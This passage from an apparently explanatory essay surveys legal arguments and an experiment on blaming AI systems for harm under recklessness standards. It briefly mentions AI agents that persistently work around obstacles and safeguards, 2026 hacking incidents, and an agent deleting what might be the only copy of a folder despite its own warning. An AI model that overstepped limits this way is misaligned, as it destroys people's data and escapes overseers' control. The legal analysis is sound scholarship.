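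This argument would largely hold even if models turned out to be aware of risks, because awareness alone wouldn't give them a liberty worth protecting. But the objective standard would apply to designers and users, who do have such a liberty. Paying compensation for carelessness is normal, and Ayres and Balkin's two examples, defamation and copyright, are mainly about civil claims. If a prosecutor used the same standard to convict a programmer of a crime that requires recklessness, that would bring back something very like *Caldwell*.

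Gervais and Nay avoid this by keeping the awareness requirement and applying it to the decision to deploy an AI system. Developers are reckless if they know their agents persistently work around obstacles but still release them into hospitals or financial markets without adequate safeguards. Those who deliberately avoid testing an agent under stress may be wilfully blind, which courts can treat as knowledge. After the 2026 incidents, a company that had read Anthropic's reports and then ran similar hacking exercises without checking the internet connection could hardly claim to have been unaware of the danger.

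*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses English law, suggests that a user who falls far below their industry's normal practices may also be reckless about foreseeable harm. This is a looser use of "reckless", since someone can fall far below a standard without being aware of any risk.

Mukherjee and Chang deny that AI systems have minds, but their proposal relies more on a system's internal workings than the other proposals do. Under it, courts would treat a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for a standard of care. They would then place these on a diagram of causes and effects to trace how much each developer, company and user contributed to the harm.

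One of their cases is a collision in October 2023, when a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. The car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and began a routine manoeuvre to pull over. In human terms, the car had the facts and failed to draw the inference. That description is useful even if the car had no awareness, because it directs investigators to whoever designed a manoeuvre that didn't allow for a person under the car.

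The same approach would distinguish between the versions of the deleted folder case. In version B, where the agent wrote that it might be deleting the only copy, investigators should ask who let it delete files without requiring it to act on its own warnings. In version A, where nothing registered the risk, they should ask why nobody had trained it to look for duplicates or tested whether it did. So engineers and courts have good reason to find out what an agent represented, regardless of how the argument about Searle is resolved.

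### Whether to punish the machine

Abbott and Sarch consider cases where there is no suitable human being to punish. Suppose that two expert programmers each write part of the software for a driverless car. Their contributions interact in a way that neither could reasonably have foreseen, and the car starts steering into people who wear striped shirts. Neither programmer is a criminal, yet a person who drove like that would be.

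They sketch how a court could find that the car's software had a guilty mind. An AI system would know a fact if it had enough of the right dispositions, such as confirming the fact when asked, changing its plans if it learned the fact was false, and otherwise acting as though the fact were true. For recklessness, the relevant fact would be that there is a substantial risk. This test resembles the behavioural tests for the folder, and the system's answers to direct questions need the same caution.

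Gabriel Hallevy, whom Abbott and Sarch quote, goes further and sees no reason to spare an AI system that meets every element of an offence. Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI would be coherent but unjustified, because it would require radical legal changes, might cause conceptual confusion and could lead to AI systems acquiring rights. They argue that modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

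They also claim only that an AI system could be legally culpable, which they consider less demanding than being morally responsible. Gervais and Nay would not accept even that claim, because they think punishment presupposes something that we can blame and sanction in a morally meaningful way. Awareness therefore doesn't settle blame, since both sides could accept that an agent knew it might be deleting the only copy and still disagree about whether a conviction would mean anything.

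Discovering that the agent was conscious wouldn't settle the question either. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) notes that the indicator approach addresses how we could know whether AI systems are conscious but leaves open what we should do if they are. If an agent could suffer, we would have a new reason to be careful about punishing it, whether or not it deserved blame.

### How people judge a guilty robot

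Most people don't consult a theory of mind before blaming something. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested how readily people attribute knowledge to a machine and blame it. They recruited 614 Americans online and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too fast.

Each participant read a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence". The story stated that Jarvis knew about the pollution or that he didn't. It ended with a dry season, in which many people fell ill, or a rainy one, in which nobody did. About 43 participants read each of the 12 versions. The versions in which Jarvis knew describe something close to recklessness about people's health, since whether anyone fell ill depended on the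 weather.

Participants rated Jarvis on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers reported each effect's size as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that one factor explains after setting aside the effects of the others.

| Rating | Explained by whether Jarvis knew | Explained by whether Jarvis was a human, company or robot |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the action was | 18.9% | 0.1% (not significant) |
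| How much blame Jarvis deserved | 21.9% | 3.8% |

Participants ascribed much the same knowledge to all three kinds of agent. To check whether people were just speaking loosely, the researchers let them agree or disagree, on one screen, that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" in inverted commas, that he had information and that he was aware. If participants had thought that only the human really knew, they should have preferred the inverted commas or "had information" for the robot. They showed no significant tendency to do so.

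This is some evidence against the idea that ordinary people mean "knew" metaphorically when they talk about machines. But the story told participants that the robot knew, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have concluded this for themselves. The story also called the robot "he" and said that it could make its own decisions. And even if people mean the word literally, they could be wrong, as people were about ELIZA.

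When people fell ill, participants did blame the robot significantly less than the human or the company. They even blamed the robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when nobody did, though that difference was only just significant (p = 0.047) and could easily be due to chance. One explanation Stuart and Kneer suggest is that people look for a responsible human once there are real victims. Earlier experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people sometimes blame robots more than humans for harmful decisions, so the pattern probably depends on the scenario.

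The study also predates ChatGPT, and people who now use language models every day might answer differently. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, reviewed research from psychology, law and other fields on the public's desire to punish AI, and found that this desire is still poorly understood. They warn of a "satisfaction gap" if courts' treatment of harmful AI systems falls short of what the public expects. Victims might feel cheated if nobody is punished, and just as cheated if the only defendant is a piece of software.
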